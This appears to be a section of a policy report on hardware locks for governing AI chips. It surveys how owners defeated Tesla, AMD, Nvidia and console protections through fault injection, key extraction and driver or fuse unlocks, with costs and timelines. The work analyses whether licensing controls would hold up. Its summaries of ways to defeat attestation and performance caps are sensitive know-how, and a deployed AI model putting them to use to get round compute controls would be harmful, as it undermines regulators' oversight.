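Tesla's customers had more reason to try. *Tesla Hackers Find 'Unpatchable' Jailbreak to Unlock Paid Features for Free* (Stumpf, 2023) describes a $2,000 software upgrade that takes half a second off a car's 0–60 mph time. Tesla also charged to turn on rear seat heaters it had already installed, until it began activating them on new cars at no extra cost in 2021.

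In August 2023, three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin and an independent researcher, Oleg Drokin, presented an attack on the infotainment computer in recent Teslas, which handles the screen, navigation and entertainment. They used fault injection to run their code on the small security processor inside the computer's AMD processor. The attack required physical access to the circuit board. *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Theft of In-Car Paid Features* (2023), from the news site Dark Reading, quotes one of the students, Christian Werling, as saying it also took some background in electronics and about $100 of equipment.

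The researchers could run any software on the infotainment computer. According to their own summary, in Thinkst's *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (2023), their changes survived restarts and Tesla's updates. They could also read the owner's private data and extract the secret key that identifies the car to Tesla's service network.

HKCERT's *Tesla infotainment jailbreak unlocks paid features, extracts secrets*, which carries a BleepingComputer report, quotes Werling as saying that the seat-heater demonstration relied on an old version of Tesla's firmware. In newer versions, a separate computer called the gateway blocks changes to that setting unless they have Tesla's signature. The key extraction still worked on the latest software, but anyone who wanted free heated seats or another locked feature would also have to defeat the gateway. Werling also said that news reports of the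 attack unlocking Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most expensive driver-assistance package, were false.

The widely repeated story about free heated seats was therefore out of date for cars with current firmware. The loss of the key matters more for on-chip governance because, according to the researchers, an owner could use it to move a car's identity to another car computer without Tesla's help. Drokin had repairs in mind. A used Model 3 computer costs $200 to $400 on eBay, against $1,700 to $2,700 from Tesla, but without the right keys the car loses its app access, updates and other Tesla services. A smuggler could misuse the same ability, and O'Gara and colleagues worry about this kind of copied identity in location checks for AI chips.

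The gateway is encouraging because Tesla put the final check in a component that doesn't rely on the more exposed infotainment computer, so taking over that computer was not enough. A governed server could separate its checks in a similar way. But the group didn't report a serious attempt to break the gateway, so the result doesn't prove that the gateway is secure.

Werling said that Tesla's physical security approached that of well-secured phones, which is very unusual for a carmaker. But it gave Tesla little protection against a weakness in another company's component. Tesla told the researchers it was working on the problems they found, but Werling said the underlying vulnerability "cannot be mitigated without upgrading the CPUs".

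### The processor underneath

The weakness was already public when the Tesla group started. AMD's secure processor, introduced in 2013, is the root of trust for the company's modern chips. It starts before the main processor cores, runs from boot ROM and checks the signatures on the firmware that follows.

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren et al., 2021) showed that briefly disturbing the chip's power supply could make the boot ROM accept firmware that AMD had not signed. The attack worked on three generations of AMD server processors, Zen 1 to Zen 3. The main equipment cost less than $50. Preparing one server took under four hours, and the attack then ran automatically. AMD had been selling Zen processors for about four years by then.

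The researchers concluded that AMD could not easily mitigate the attack because it targets the boot ROM and doesn't rely on a programming mistake. They proposed changes for future processors, such as circuits that detect sudden voltage shifts. They thought a patented Nvidia design for such a detector was promising, but warned that it might still miss some disturbances.

AMD had already prepared for stolen keys in the attestation system for its encrypted virtual machines. Each chip's attestation key depends on its firmware version, so a key stolen through a firmware flaw stops being useful after an update. The chip derives the secret for each version by applying a one-way function to a secret in its fuses, more times for older firmware than for newer. Someone with the secret for version 10 can work out the one for version 9, but not the one for version 11.

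This works well against an attacker who obtains a secret partway down the chain. But Buhren and Krachenfels got the secret at the top. They could then calculate valid keys for every firmware version, including those AMD had not yet released, so a firmware update could not lock them out.

They suggest deriving the key from the firmware's contents instead of its version number, so that an attacker who ran altered firmware would get a key that nobody accepts. The drawbacks are that even a harmless update changes the key and that a chip can no longer produce keys for older firmware. The second might inconvenience a cloud company, but a regulator would probably welcome it, since returning to old firmware is one way for an owner to escape a licensing scheme.

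In 2023 the Berlin researchers used the weakness to attack the trusted platform module (TPM), which on many PCs is a program running on the secure processor. A TPM stores a computer's secrets and releases them only under set conditions, for instance when the computer has started with approved software. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) describes how they extracted everything the TPM was protecting, including the key to an encrypted disk. They needed two to three hours with the computer and less than $200 of equipment. Adapting the attack to each new motherboard took a few hours of work.

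Their figures for PINs are a good illustration of what an owner gains by getting secrets out of a chip. A TPM normally slows down guessing, and Windows can limit it to one attempt every ten minutes. Once the secrets are out, the attacker can guess on an ordinary graphics card, at about 1,000 attempts a second. The researchers estimate how long it takes to find the right answer:

| PIN or password | While the TPM enforces the limit | After the secrets are out |
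|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 3.5 days | Half a second |
| 10 digits | 7.3 months | 33 seconds |
| 10 characters | 41 years | 34 minutes |
| 20 characters | 1.3 million years | 2.1 years |

The short PIN protected the device only while the hardware enforced the limit on guesses, but the long password gives some protection by itself. A chip licence has both kinds of protection. Forging the regulator's signature is a mathematical problem that having the chip doesn't make easier. The meter that counts down the allowance is more like the limit on guesses, because it protects nothing once the owner controls the hardware that runs it.

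### Outside the threat model

AMD acknowledged the 2021 findings but gave the researchers no official statement. In August 2023, it published *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, a bulletin on the TPM attack. AMD rated the severity as high but said that the method works only on individual units and requires prolonged physical access, and that "physical attacks are not part of the threat protection model" for these products. It offered no firmware fix but suggested that computer makers look into using a separate security controller if the board has one. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit*, AMD told the press that it was working on new hardware protections for future products.

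AMD is right that an attacker must repeat the attack on each chip to get its secrets. Its exclusion of physical attacks is harder to reconcile with how people use the product. Jacob and colleagues point out that Microsoft sells its disk encryption as protection for lost and stolen computers, and a thief has the computer for as long as they like.

The need to attack each unit individually is also less reassuring for attestation, because one successful extraction may be enough. Buhren and Krachenfels note that an attacker can buy any suitable AMD processor, extract its key in private and use the key to impersonate a genuine machine elsewhere.

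The problem continued after Zen 3. In August 2025 AMD published a bulletin, indexed in Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025), about a similar attack on a Zen 4 desktop processor, and again put it outside the threat model. AMD may have finished much of that design before the 2021 paper came out. In another bulletin from the same day, indexed in Vulners' *Voltage Fault Injection on SEV Virtual Machines* (2025), AMD was more optimistic about servers, writing that integrity checks in its newer server processors "may deter" this kind of attack. That claim is cautious, and a regulator would want independent testing.

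AMD does sometimes fix vulnerabilities it considers out of scope. In October 2025 it said it planned no mitigation for a physical attack on server memory because the attack was out of scope (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). But in August 2026 it disclosed another physical attack, which might let somebody run code on the secure processor, and supplied firmware fixes. The first fix had been available since November 2025 (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, 2026). Perhaps AMD treated the two attacks differently because firmware could help only against the second.

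AMD explicitly declined to promise that its secure processor would resist attacks by someone with physical possession of the chip. A governance scheme that relied on such a processor would need that promise.

### A flaw that AMD could fix

In February 2025 AMD and Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD's processors check the signatures on microcode, the processor's replaceable internal code. Google's researchers had found that an attacker with administrator access could make a processor accept microcode that AMD had not signed. This flaw, CVE-2024-56161, was in some ways worse than the fault-injection problem, although AMD could repair it. An attacker needed no equipment, and the flaw affected five generations of processor, including Zen 5, which AMD added to the list in April 2025.

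AMD's bulletin on the flaw shows that the company had sent fixes for most of its affected server processors to computer makers in December 2024. The flaw became public before the planned announcement. TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* reports that Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, noticed in January that an Asus update page already mentioned a patch for it. Any company that receives a fix early can reveal the flaw this way. AMD aimed to release fixes for some processors later, in April or May.

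Although AMD's description places the faulty check in ROM, AMD could still address the flaw by supplying new microcode that stops attackers from loading their own, much as Apple changed the iPhone's operating system to block access to registers it could not remove. A similar update can't prevent fault injection on the secure processor, because the attacker takes control before any replaceable code has run.

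Jacob and colleagues also describe an ordinary mistake in the boot ROM of Zen 1 and the closely related Zen+ processors. Exploiting it was an easier way to extract the chips' secrets than fault injection, and AMD could correct it only in later designs.

| Weakness | What an attacker needs | Remedy for chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection, Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Physical access and cheap equipment | No firmware fix |
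| Boot ROM mistake, Zen 1 and Zen+ | Ability to alter the computer's stored firmware | None |
| Microcode signature check, Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Administrator access | Microcode update |
| Access to an on-chip debug interface, Epyc servers | Privileged access | Firmware update |

The last entry comes from a bulletin that AMD (2026) published in February. In May, AMD (2026) announced fixes for further flaws, including one in which a missing lock on some registers might let an administrator run code on the secure processor. This flaw and the one in the last entry resemble the debug and test functions that other manufacturers left open, but AMD could fix them with an update. A governed chip would probably need such fixes every few months, and its owner would have the administrator access that these flaws require.

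People other than a server's owner can check whether AMD's fix for the microcode flaw is installed. A customer with an encrypted virtual machine can do this through attestation, and refuse to use the server if the fix is missing. A regulator could refuse to renew a licence for the same reason.

The unrepairable flaw makes it harder to verify that the repairable one has been fixed. Buhren and Krachenfels calculated attestation keys for every firmware version of a Zen 3 server processor. An owner who had done the same could sign a false statement that the microcode fix was installed. AMD's fix works for an honest owner of that processor, but a distant regulator can no longer tell from attestation alone which owners are honest.

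### What the lock is worth to the person breaking it

People put some effort into unlocking paid features even when the features are worth relatively little. Stumpf notes that Tesla spent time blocking devices that gave owners more performance without paying Tesla for it, and that the companies selling the devices responded with more hardware. HotHardware's *AMD Chip Flaw Allows Free Tesla Paid Car Features And It's Unpatchable* put the price of the features that the 2023 attack seemed to expose in the hundreds of dollars, well below the $6,000 and $15,000 that Tesla then charged for its driver-assistance packages.

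An individual car owner would save too little to justify much research into breaking the lock. If a way around it costs $100,000 to find and saves each owner $2,000, more than 50 owners have to split the cost before they save money. Someone therefore has to turn the method into a product and sell it. Werling said this might be possible with the Tesla attack, but that his group had no plans to do it and that the business would be legally and economically questionable.

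The owner of a large AI cluster doesn't need a market. The shipments to Russia that AI Frontiers describes contained more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million, or up to about $37,500 each. Suppose those chips had needed licences, and that defeating the lock took $10 million of research and then three hours of a technician's time per chip, at $60 an hour. The cost per chip would be

$10,000,000 ÷ 8,000 + 3 × $60 = $1,430

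which is about 4% of what the chip was worth. These figures are invented, and a good lock might cost far more to defeat. But the research budget could rise to $100 million and the whole effort would still cost only about a third of the value of the hardware. The three hours, which AMD would call prolonged physical access, add less than half a percent of the chip's value.

Tesla and Intel can also discourage tampering in ways that a regulator could not use against a smuggler. A driver who tampers with a Tesla may lose the app, software updates and the goodwill of the only company that fully supports the car, and Intel's business customers could have lost their warranties. The buyer of a smuggled accelerator has no such relationship to protect. That buyer also has a stronger reason to break the lock, because the chip is worthless without a licence, while a Tesla owner loses only a feature such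 as a seat heater.

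## Nvidia's own performance locks: mining limits and restricted cards

Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI accelerators, has often sold GPUs that can do more than it lets their owners do. It has slowed cryptocurrency mining on gaming cards, halved the speed of some AI arithmetic on gaming cards, and disabled most of the memory on a card meant for miners. Owners have bypassed all of these limits. These limits are the closest precedents for a performance cap on an AI accelerator, because the people breaking them wanted more computing power for their money.

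### The mining limiter

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by running huge numbers of repetitive calculations. In early 2021, mining the currency Ethereum on GPUs was so profitable that gamers struggled to buy graphics cards. In response, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that its new gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Miners could instead buy from a new product line called CMP, which couldn't do graphics.

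Nvidia said it wanted to leave more cards for gamers, but Smith (2021) points out in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that it also had commercial motives. CMP cards sold for higher prices, and if miners bought fewer gaming cards, they would have fewer to resell when the boom ended, as many had done in 2018.

Nvidia was confident in the lock. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes its head of GeForce publicity as saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware "prevents removal of the hash rate limiter". (The hash rate is the mining speed.)

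The card went on sale on 25 February 2021. Within three weeks Nvidia had released a test driver that lacked the complete limiter, so people could mine at full speed. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that this came too late because the driver had no expiry date and anyone with a copy could pass it on. The card accepted the driver because it had Nvidia's genuine signature.

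The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while most industrial miners used Linux, and some of the limiter's other checks still worked. But the lock had failed without any attack, because Nvidia had signed the wrong file and the signature check correctly accepted it.

Petrie's licensing scheme includes rollback protection for this kind of mistake, and Nvidia adopted something similar in May 2021. Smith reports that the firmware on revised cards rejected any driver older than a set version. Nvidia also extended the limiter to three more powerful models, but Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, specified that it would apply only to newly made cards, so people who already owned those models kept their full mining speed. A governance rule that relied on new hardware would likewise not restrict chips already sold.

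### How miners got their speed back

Miners got around the improved limiter in stages. By August 2021 the mining company NiceHash had software that reached 70% of full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Some miners also mined two currencies at once, which used the card's full capacity, though only part of it went to Ethereum.

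In early 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have broken into Nvidia. PortSwigger's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers* reports that one of the group's demands was that Nvidia remove its mining limiter. Lapsus$ also threatened to publish a way around the limiter, but never seems to have done so.

In May 2022 NiceHash released software that restored full speed on all but two of the limited models. A Polish test site confirmed this on one card, the RTX 3080 Ti, whose speed rose from between 85 and 88 million calculations a second to 117 million. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* notes that some owners of other models saw no improvement, and that some supposed unlocks contained malware. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that later that month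 NiceHash got the two remaining models, which had a newer version of the limiter, to 90% of full speed.

The improved limiter was therefore partially defeated after about three months and completely defeated after about a year. Partial defeats matter for a performance cap because a miner who went from 50% to 70% of full speed got 40% more work from the same card.

NiceHash's success also answers a question left open by the Tesla attack, which was whether anyone would turn a method into a product. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn a profit of around $5 a day. If the limiter halved that, a business with 10,000 cards would lose

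10,000 × $2.50 = $25,000

a day, or about $9 million a year. Miners had good reason to use any software that recovered the money, and NiceHash already had a way to distribute it to them. Each further card cost almost nothing to unlock.

The limiter also had an easier task than many governance mechanisms would. It had to recognise only Ethereum mining, which is unusual because it consists almost entirely of reading from random places in memory. Smith thought it "rather easy to tell apart" from games and other computing. A rule that restricted training AI models but allowed their everyday use would be harder to enforce this way, since both rely heavily on the same arithmetic. Owners could also disguise one as the other, much as miners changed their workload by adding a second currency. These difficulties support Petrie's decision to have licences cover all computation, whatever its purpose.

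In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need mining. About a month later Nvidia released a driver without the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes a test with a similar currency where an RTX 3080 Ti sped up from 75 million calculations a second to more than 103 million. Mining was unprofitable at either speed by then. It's hard to say whether the limiter got many more cards to gamers, because mining profits had been falling for much of 2022.

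Nvidia had now lifted the limit twice, once by accident and once on purpose, and both times an ordinary driver was enough. Nvidia was entitled to end its own scheme, and doing so harmed nobody, but a regulator probably shouldn't accept a cap that the vendor can remove alone. Petrie wants several regulators to sign each licence, and the same requirement could apply to any driver or firmware that affects the cap.

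### Why chip makers disable parts of their chips

Large chips rarely come out of the factory perfect. A GPU contains many copies of the same processing unit, and a speck of dust or a slight flaw in the silicon can ruin one copy without affecting the rest. The maker can disable the faulty units and sell the chip as a less powerful model, a practice called binning.

A made-up example shows why this is worthwhile. Suppose a chip has 128 units and each has a 1% chance of being faulty. The chance that all of them work is

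0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%

so a maker who sold only perfect chips would throw away nearly three quarters of them. If it promised customers only 108 working units, it could sell practically all of them. To make the chips identical, it would disable some good units on most of them.

Makers also disable working parts so that they can sell one chip design at several prices, a practice economists call market segmentation. Customers with smaller budgets can buy a cheaper version, restricted enough that customers who need the full chip still pay full price. Ernicke's *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* points out that makers use the same technique for both purposes, and that buyers usually can't tell which purpose explains a particular card.

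A setting that disables broken parts of a chip needs little protection, because nobody gains by turning them back on. If the maker uses the same setting to disable working parts, it becomes a lock, and its strength depends on whether the designers expected anyone to attack it.

### A mining card with an A100 inside

The CMP 170HX, the top model in Nvidia's mining line, came out in September 2021. It uses the same chip as the A100, which was then Nvidia's main AI accelerator. Nvidia left only 70 of the chip's 128 processing units active in the mining card, compared with 108 in an ordinary A100. The 8 GB version physically contains 80 GB of memory, but its owner could use only a tenth of it. Nvidia also slowed the card's connection to the rest of the computer, which TechPowerUp describes as a deliberate step to prevent uses other than mining.

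Nvidia's flagship cryptomining card, the CMP 170HX, was listed at US$4,500 (Tyson, 2021, *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500*). After Ethereum mining ended, the card had little use. Demand for AI hardware and a shortage of memory chips followed, and in the summer of 2026 somebody released free software that unlocked much of the card's memory.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported in August that the software raised the memory of the 8 GB version to 64 GB and that of a 10 GB version to 40 GB. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* also reports 64 GB for the 8 GB version, but up to 80 GB for some of the 10 GB cards. The software needed no special equipment, so this was a class break.

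Some of the card's other limits remained for a while. The post *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)* on Nvidia's developer forum gives measurements from eight unlocked cards rented in July. One standard kind of arithmetic had gone from 0.39 to 12.6 trillion operations a second, about 32 times as fast. But 8-bit arithmetic, which many people use to run AI models cheaply, was still nearly four times slower than 16-bit arithmetic, whereas on an A100 it is twice as fast. The connection to the computer still ran at about 1 GB a second, so filling 64 GB of memory would take over a minute. These are one person's results, but they suggest that Nvidia used several separate locks and that the software opened only some of them.

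### The November attack

On 10 November 2026, a developer known as Kate published a way to unlock the inactive parts of the chip. Nvidia uses fuses to record which parts are active, and a controller on the chip is supposed to block changes after manufacture. Kate used fault injection to bypass this protection.

Ernicke reports that, once unlocked, nine of the ten cards Kate examined had all 80 GB of working memory, and the tenth had 64 GB. Kate checked this with heavy memory tests and real AI software. Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, adds that unlocked cards had 120 to 126 active processing units, more than an A100. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *80 GB VRAM-ra hackelték az Nvidia bányászkártyáját* (2026), the attack also restored a faster connection to the computer and the links that let several GPUs work together.

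Ten cards is a small sample, and even if Kate had picked them at random, the true share of cards with 80 GB of good memory could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Ernicke warns that the result may not hold for every card and doesn't settle whether Nvidia disabled the parts because of defects, to segment the market, or both. Tom's Hardware describes the mining cards as made from chips that fell short of the A100's standards. Both accounts could be true, since a chip can fail for one reason and still have plenty of good memory.

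In early tests of 16-bit arithmetic, the unlocked card scored about 18% higher than an A100, and many headlines said that it beats the A100. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that this claim rests on a single benchmark. The score is believable, because having 120 to 126 units instead of the A100's 108 would by itself explain a gain of 11% to 17%. But it doesn't show that the card would be faster at training a model or serving one to users.

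The attack takes more effort than installing software. It involves soldering and one to 48 hours of repeated attempts per card, and a mistake can ruin the card. The change to the fuses is permanent, so the owner only has to do it once.

Kate's custom circuit board cost about $8 to $10. That figure leaves out the research, which is part of the one-off cost *F*. The hours of work and the ruined cards add to *c*, the cost of each further chip, but neither would put off a determined owner. Suppose a company had 10,000 such cards, that each took 24 hours on average, and that it could work on 100 at a time. It would need

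10,000 × 24 ÷ 100 = 2,400 hours

which is 100 days.

Hacking mining cards would still save a lot of money if some of them broke. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack* compares a $2,500 mining card with a $20,000 A100. If the attack ruined half the cards, each working one would cost $5,000 plus labour, or about a quarter of the price of an A100. This attack scales fairly well, contrary to Ansari's argument that physical attacks don't.

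The same prices show how much the lock had been worth. Tom's Hardware put the price of a mining card at $250 in August. The price passed $1,000 that month and reached about $2,500 by November. The memory shortage may explain part of the rise, but buyers were clearly paying for memory that the card had always contained.

The lock held for nearly five years, from September 2021 until the summer of 2026, but this probably overstates its strength. For much of that time the card was either mining profitably, which needed no extra memory, or nearly worthless. The lock failed soon after the hidden memory became valuable. An accelerator under export controls would be valuable to its owner from the first day, so its locks are unlikely to be left alone for as long.

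### What Nvidia could do about it

HardverFokusz.hu reports that Kate told Nvidia about the weakness before publishing. Nvidia does not appear to have replied publicly to this attack or to the summer's software release.

Nvidia has few good options for cards already sold. It could release drivers that don't work with altered cards, but an owner could keep using an older driver. Fuses are only as secure as the circuit that controls who can change them, and once an owner has changed them, Nvidia can't reverse the changes. The permanence that designers value in fuses then prevents Nvidia from undoing the unlock.

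The tenth card suggests a more durable kind of limit. Its owner got only 64 GB because the rest of the memory didn't work. Attacking a fuse or a signature can't restore a part that is broken or missing, so a maker who wanted a cap to last could leave out the extra memory or processing units. The maker would then have to design and manufacture a separate chip, or at least assemble a separate package, and would lose some of the savings that make binning attractive. A government might reasonably think that worth paying for in a product that sells in the hundreds of thousands.

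### Half speed on gaming cards

Another of Nvidia's limits was defeated in October 2026. The limit makes GeForce gaming cards run one of the most common kinds of AI arithmetic at half speed. This arithmetic, which most AI training depends on, multiplies numbers in a compact format and adds up the results in a more precise one. Some workstation cards that Nvidia builds on the same chips run it at full speed.

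Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* notes that Nvidia included the limit in its published specifications. The limit affects three generations of cards, released from 2018 to 2022, and had lasted between four and eight years when one developer published free software that removed it from the middle generation. Others then adapted the software to the remaining two. To use it, the owner needs control of the computer but doesn't have to touch the card.

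TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* (2026) collects the measurements, most of which come from the developers themselves:

| What they measured | Gain in speed |
|---|---|
| RTX 4090, peak rate of the limited arithmetic | 100% |
| RTX 3090 Ti, matrix multiplication in a common AI format | 80% |
| RTX 2080 Ti, matrix multiplication | 36% to 64% |
| RTX 4090, realistic matrix workloads on another owner's card | 12% to 34% |
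| Chatbots, reading the user's prompt | 14% to 36% |
| Chatbots, writing the answer | Almost none |

The gains shrink because real programs spend only part of their time on the limited arithmetic. If a job spends half its time on that arithmetic, doubling the arithmetic speed cuts the total time by a quarter, which makes the job 33% faster. When a chatbot writes an answer, the card spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so faster arithmetic barely helps. Image generation and further training of existing models should benefit most.

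The developers disagree about the risk of damage. One thinks damage is very unlikely because the card's normal power and temperature controls still work. Another warns that the unlocked circuits draw a lot of power and that running them at full load might harm the hardware.

These results show that the effect of a performance cap depends heavily on what a regulator chooses to limit. A limit on arithmetic slows training but hardly slows a chatbot's answers. On the CMP 170HX, the limit on memory probably mattered more than the limit on processing units, because a large model that doesn't fit in a card's memory may not run on it at all. Removing a cap can also double a chip's peak speed while adding only 12% to 34% to its useful work, so a rule based on peak speed could make a breach look worse than it is.

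### Limits on chips for export

Since October 2022, US export rules have set performance thresholds for chips sold to China, and Nvidia has designed reduced versions of its accelerators to stay below them. The first was the A800, an A100 whose links to other GPUs ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Nvidia told Reuters in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The United States tightened the rules a year later, and the A800 also needed an export licence from then on.

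Nvidia's statement rules out a simple change of software, but it doesn't specify whether Nvidia set the limit in fuses, firmware or physical wiring, or whether an owner could remove it by modifying the hardware. The published specifications of an export model give its speed, which the export rules restrict, but not how Nvidia limits that speed. The 2026 attacks don't show this either, because they concern older cards that Nvidia restricted for its own commercial reasons.

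A limit can also be missing from some chips. Tom's Hardware found Chinese sellers on eBay offering a version of the A100 with 7,936 active cores, about 15% more than the standard 6,912, for $18,000 to $19,800. Nobody outside Nvidia seems to know whether these were leaked engineering samples or chips made for a particular customer.

The government that writes the thresholds can find out how the limits work more easily than the public can. It could require the vendor to disclose in confidence how it sets each limit, and have an independent laboratory try to remove the limit before approving the chip for export. It could also ask for a count of the engineering samples.

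## Game consoles: the Nintendo Switch and the Xbox One

Game consoles are probably the most familiar computers designed to restrict what their owners can do with them. Makers often sell a console for less than it costs to produce and earn the money back on games, so an owner who plays pirated copies can leave the maker with a loss. Makers also want to stop cheating, which drives honest players away from online games. A console therefore runs only software that its maker has approved, and uses secure boot to enforce this.

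Chen (2019) observed in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, the abstract of a talk about Microsoft's Xbox One, that manufacturers had tried to prevent piracy on nearly every console since the first Atari, and that hackers had got around the protections each time. The Xbox One was meant to be an exception, and had been on sale for nearly six years when Chen wrote. The Nintendo Switch had lasted 13 months before hackers got around its protections.

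### A mistake in the Switch's boot ROM

Nintendo launched the Switch in March 2017 with an Nvidia Tegra processor. In April 2018 Katherine Temkin, of the hacking group ReSwitched, and a second group, fail0verflow, published ways to run unapproved software on it. GamesIndustry.biz's *Unpatchable hardware exploit leaves Nintendo facing security nightmare* reports that both methods relied on a flaw in the processor's boot ROM, and that the hackers had notified Nintendo, Nvidia and Google about three months earlier.

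Temkin had planned to withhold the full details until June unless someone else published first. According to The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018), a third group, Team Xecuter, was already working with the same flaw or a very similar one. When several groups are close to finding the same flaw, a vendor can't count on them to keep it secret for long.

The official US record, NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, describes a programming error in the chip's recovery mode that let someone with physical access run unverified code. Recovery modes let engineers repair a device whose normal software no longer starts. Like the factory test functions described earlier, they are a built-in way around the usual protections.

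Owners could carry out the attack without a laboratory. They had to repeat it every time the console started, but this was a minor inconvenience for those who wanted free games.

Nintendo could not repair the consoles it had already sold because the flawed code was in the chip's boot ROM. Neowin's *Immutable Nvidia Tegra bootROM flaw opens door to Nintendo Switch exploits* quotes ReSwitched as saying that the factory had blown a fuse that prevented any later change to this code. Nintendo could still update the software that runs after the boot ROM, but the attacker had already taken control by then, as with AMD's secure processor.

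Daring Fireball's *Nvidia Tegra Flaw Allows Nintendo Switch to Be Jailbroken* (2018) put the number of vulnerable devices at 14 million or more. SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018) reported that Google's Pixel C tablet and Nvidia's own Shield media player used the same chip. This was a very large class break. Even if the research had cost $10 million, which is surely far too high, that would have been about 71 cents per console.

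The remedy was to correct the chips in new consoles. HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks* reports that corrected Switches had reached the shops and that the existing method did not work on them. But the old consoles kept the flaw. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a public catalogue of threats to embedded devices, uses the Switch as an example of a root of trust that nobody can patch.

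Nintendo could in theory have replaced every console, but at the $300 launch price it would have given away $4.2 billion worth of hardware. An accelerator vendor would face a similar bill to replace the chips in one frontier developer's cluster. At $37,500 per chip, the value of those smuggled to Russia, 100,000 chips come to $3.75 billion.

Daring Fireball wrote that the flaw fell short of a "nightmare scenario" for Nintendo because nobody could use it remotely. This meant players didn't have to fear a stranger taking over their console, but it did less to prevent piracy, where the owner is the attacker. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) pointed out that control of the system doesn't automatically let people copy games, and quoted Temkin as saying that the method was not a perfect "holy grail".

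### A flaw Nintendo could fix

Nintendo's next console, the Switch 2, shows how much the effect of a security flaw depends on where the flaw is. In October 2026, a little over a year after the console went on sale, a developer known as pepsipu demonstrated a way to run unapproved code on it through a program from Nintendo's online shop. Parreno (2026), in *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*, explains that the method did not fully compromise the console. The developer could add new characters to a racing game but could not run copied games.

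*Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) reports that Nintendo appears to have pulled the program from its shop within about a day. *Nintendo Shuts Down Switch 2 Jailbreak, Sending Hackers Back To Square One* (Walker, 2026) reports that an update had fixed the flaw by 10 November. Nintendo therefore had a fix for consoles already in people's homes less than three weeks after the first reports. An owner who keeps an old console offline may still be able to use the flaw, but that won't appeal to anyone who wants the latest games and online play.

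GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbroken for the first time thanks to AI* credits AI with enabling the discovery. If AI continues to make this research cheaper, *F*, the one-off cost of finding a defeat, will fall. Estimates based on how long older locks lasted would then overstate how long new locks will last, because people broke most of the older ones without such help.

### Designing for a hostile owner

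Microsoft had learned from the security failures of its two earlier consoles when it designed the Xbox One. Hackers broke the first Xbox (2001) in several ways. For example, Microsoft had left secret start-up code unencrypted as it travelled between chips, because it assumed that amateurs couldn't read such a fast connection. The Xbox 360 (2005) was much more secure, but hackers kept finding new attacks and Microsoft spent years revising the hardware before it closed the last known holes.

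Tony Chen began working on the security of Microsoft's next console, the Xbox One, in 2011. According to Microsoft's page *Tony Chen*, he worked with its hardware team and AMD on the design. He described the result publicly in 2019. *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), published by the firmware company 3mdeb, whose staff attended, summarises the reasoning behind the design.

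Chen assumed that the attacker would be the console's owner, who can open the case, connect equipment to anything inside and replace any part with a device that imitates it. Chen's team concluded that it could trust only the main chip. Its 28-nanometre features were too small for a pirate to alter economically, but the team assumed that an attacker would have access to every external pin.

Several decisions followed from this:

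- The console treats everything it reads from its disk, flash storage and even working memory as possibly false.
- A separate security processor inside the chip manages secure boot and uses fuses to block a return to old software.
- Each key is available only during the stage of start-up that needs it, much like the master key in Intel's Management Engine.
- Updates replace the core system software as a whole, and the console checks it at start-up, so switching the console off and on returns it to a trusted state.

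AMD helped build the Xbox One's chip, but it still excludes physical attacks from the threat model for the secure processor in its PC chips. The difference suggests that a large chip company can design against a hostile owner when a customer asks and pays for it. A regulator would have to ask for this protection just as explicitly, because ordinary buyers of accelerators have no reason to.

Microsoft also set itself an economic target. According to 3mdeb, breaking a console had to cost more than ten games, or about $600. In the formula from the first section, that means

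*F*/*N* + *c* > $600

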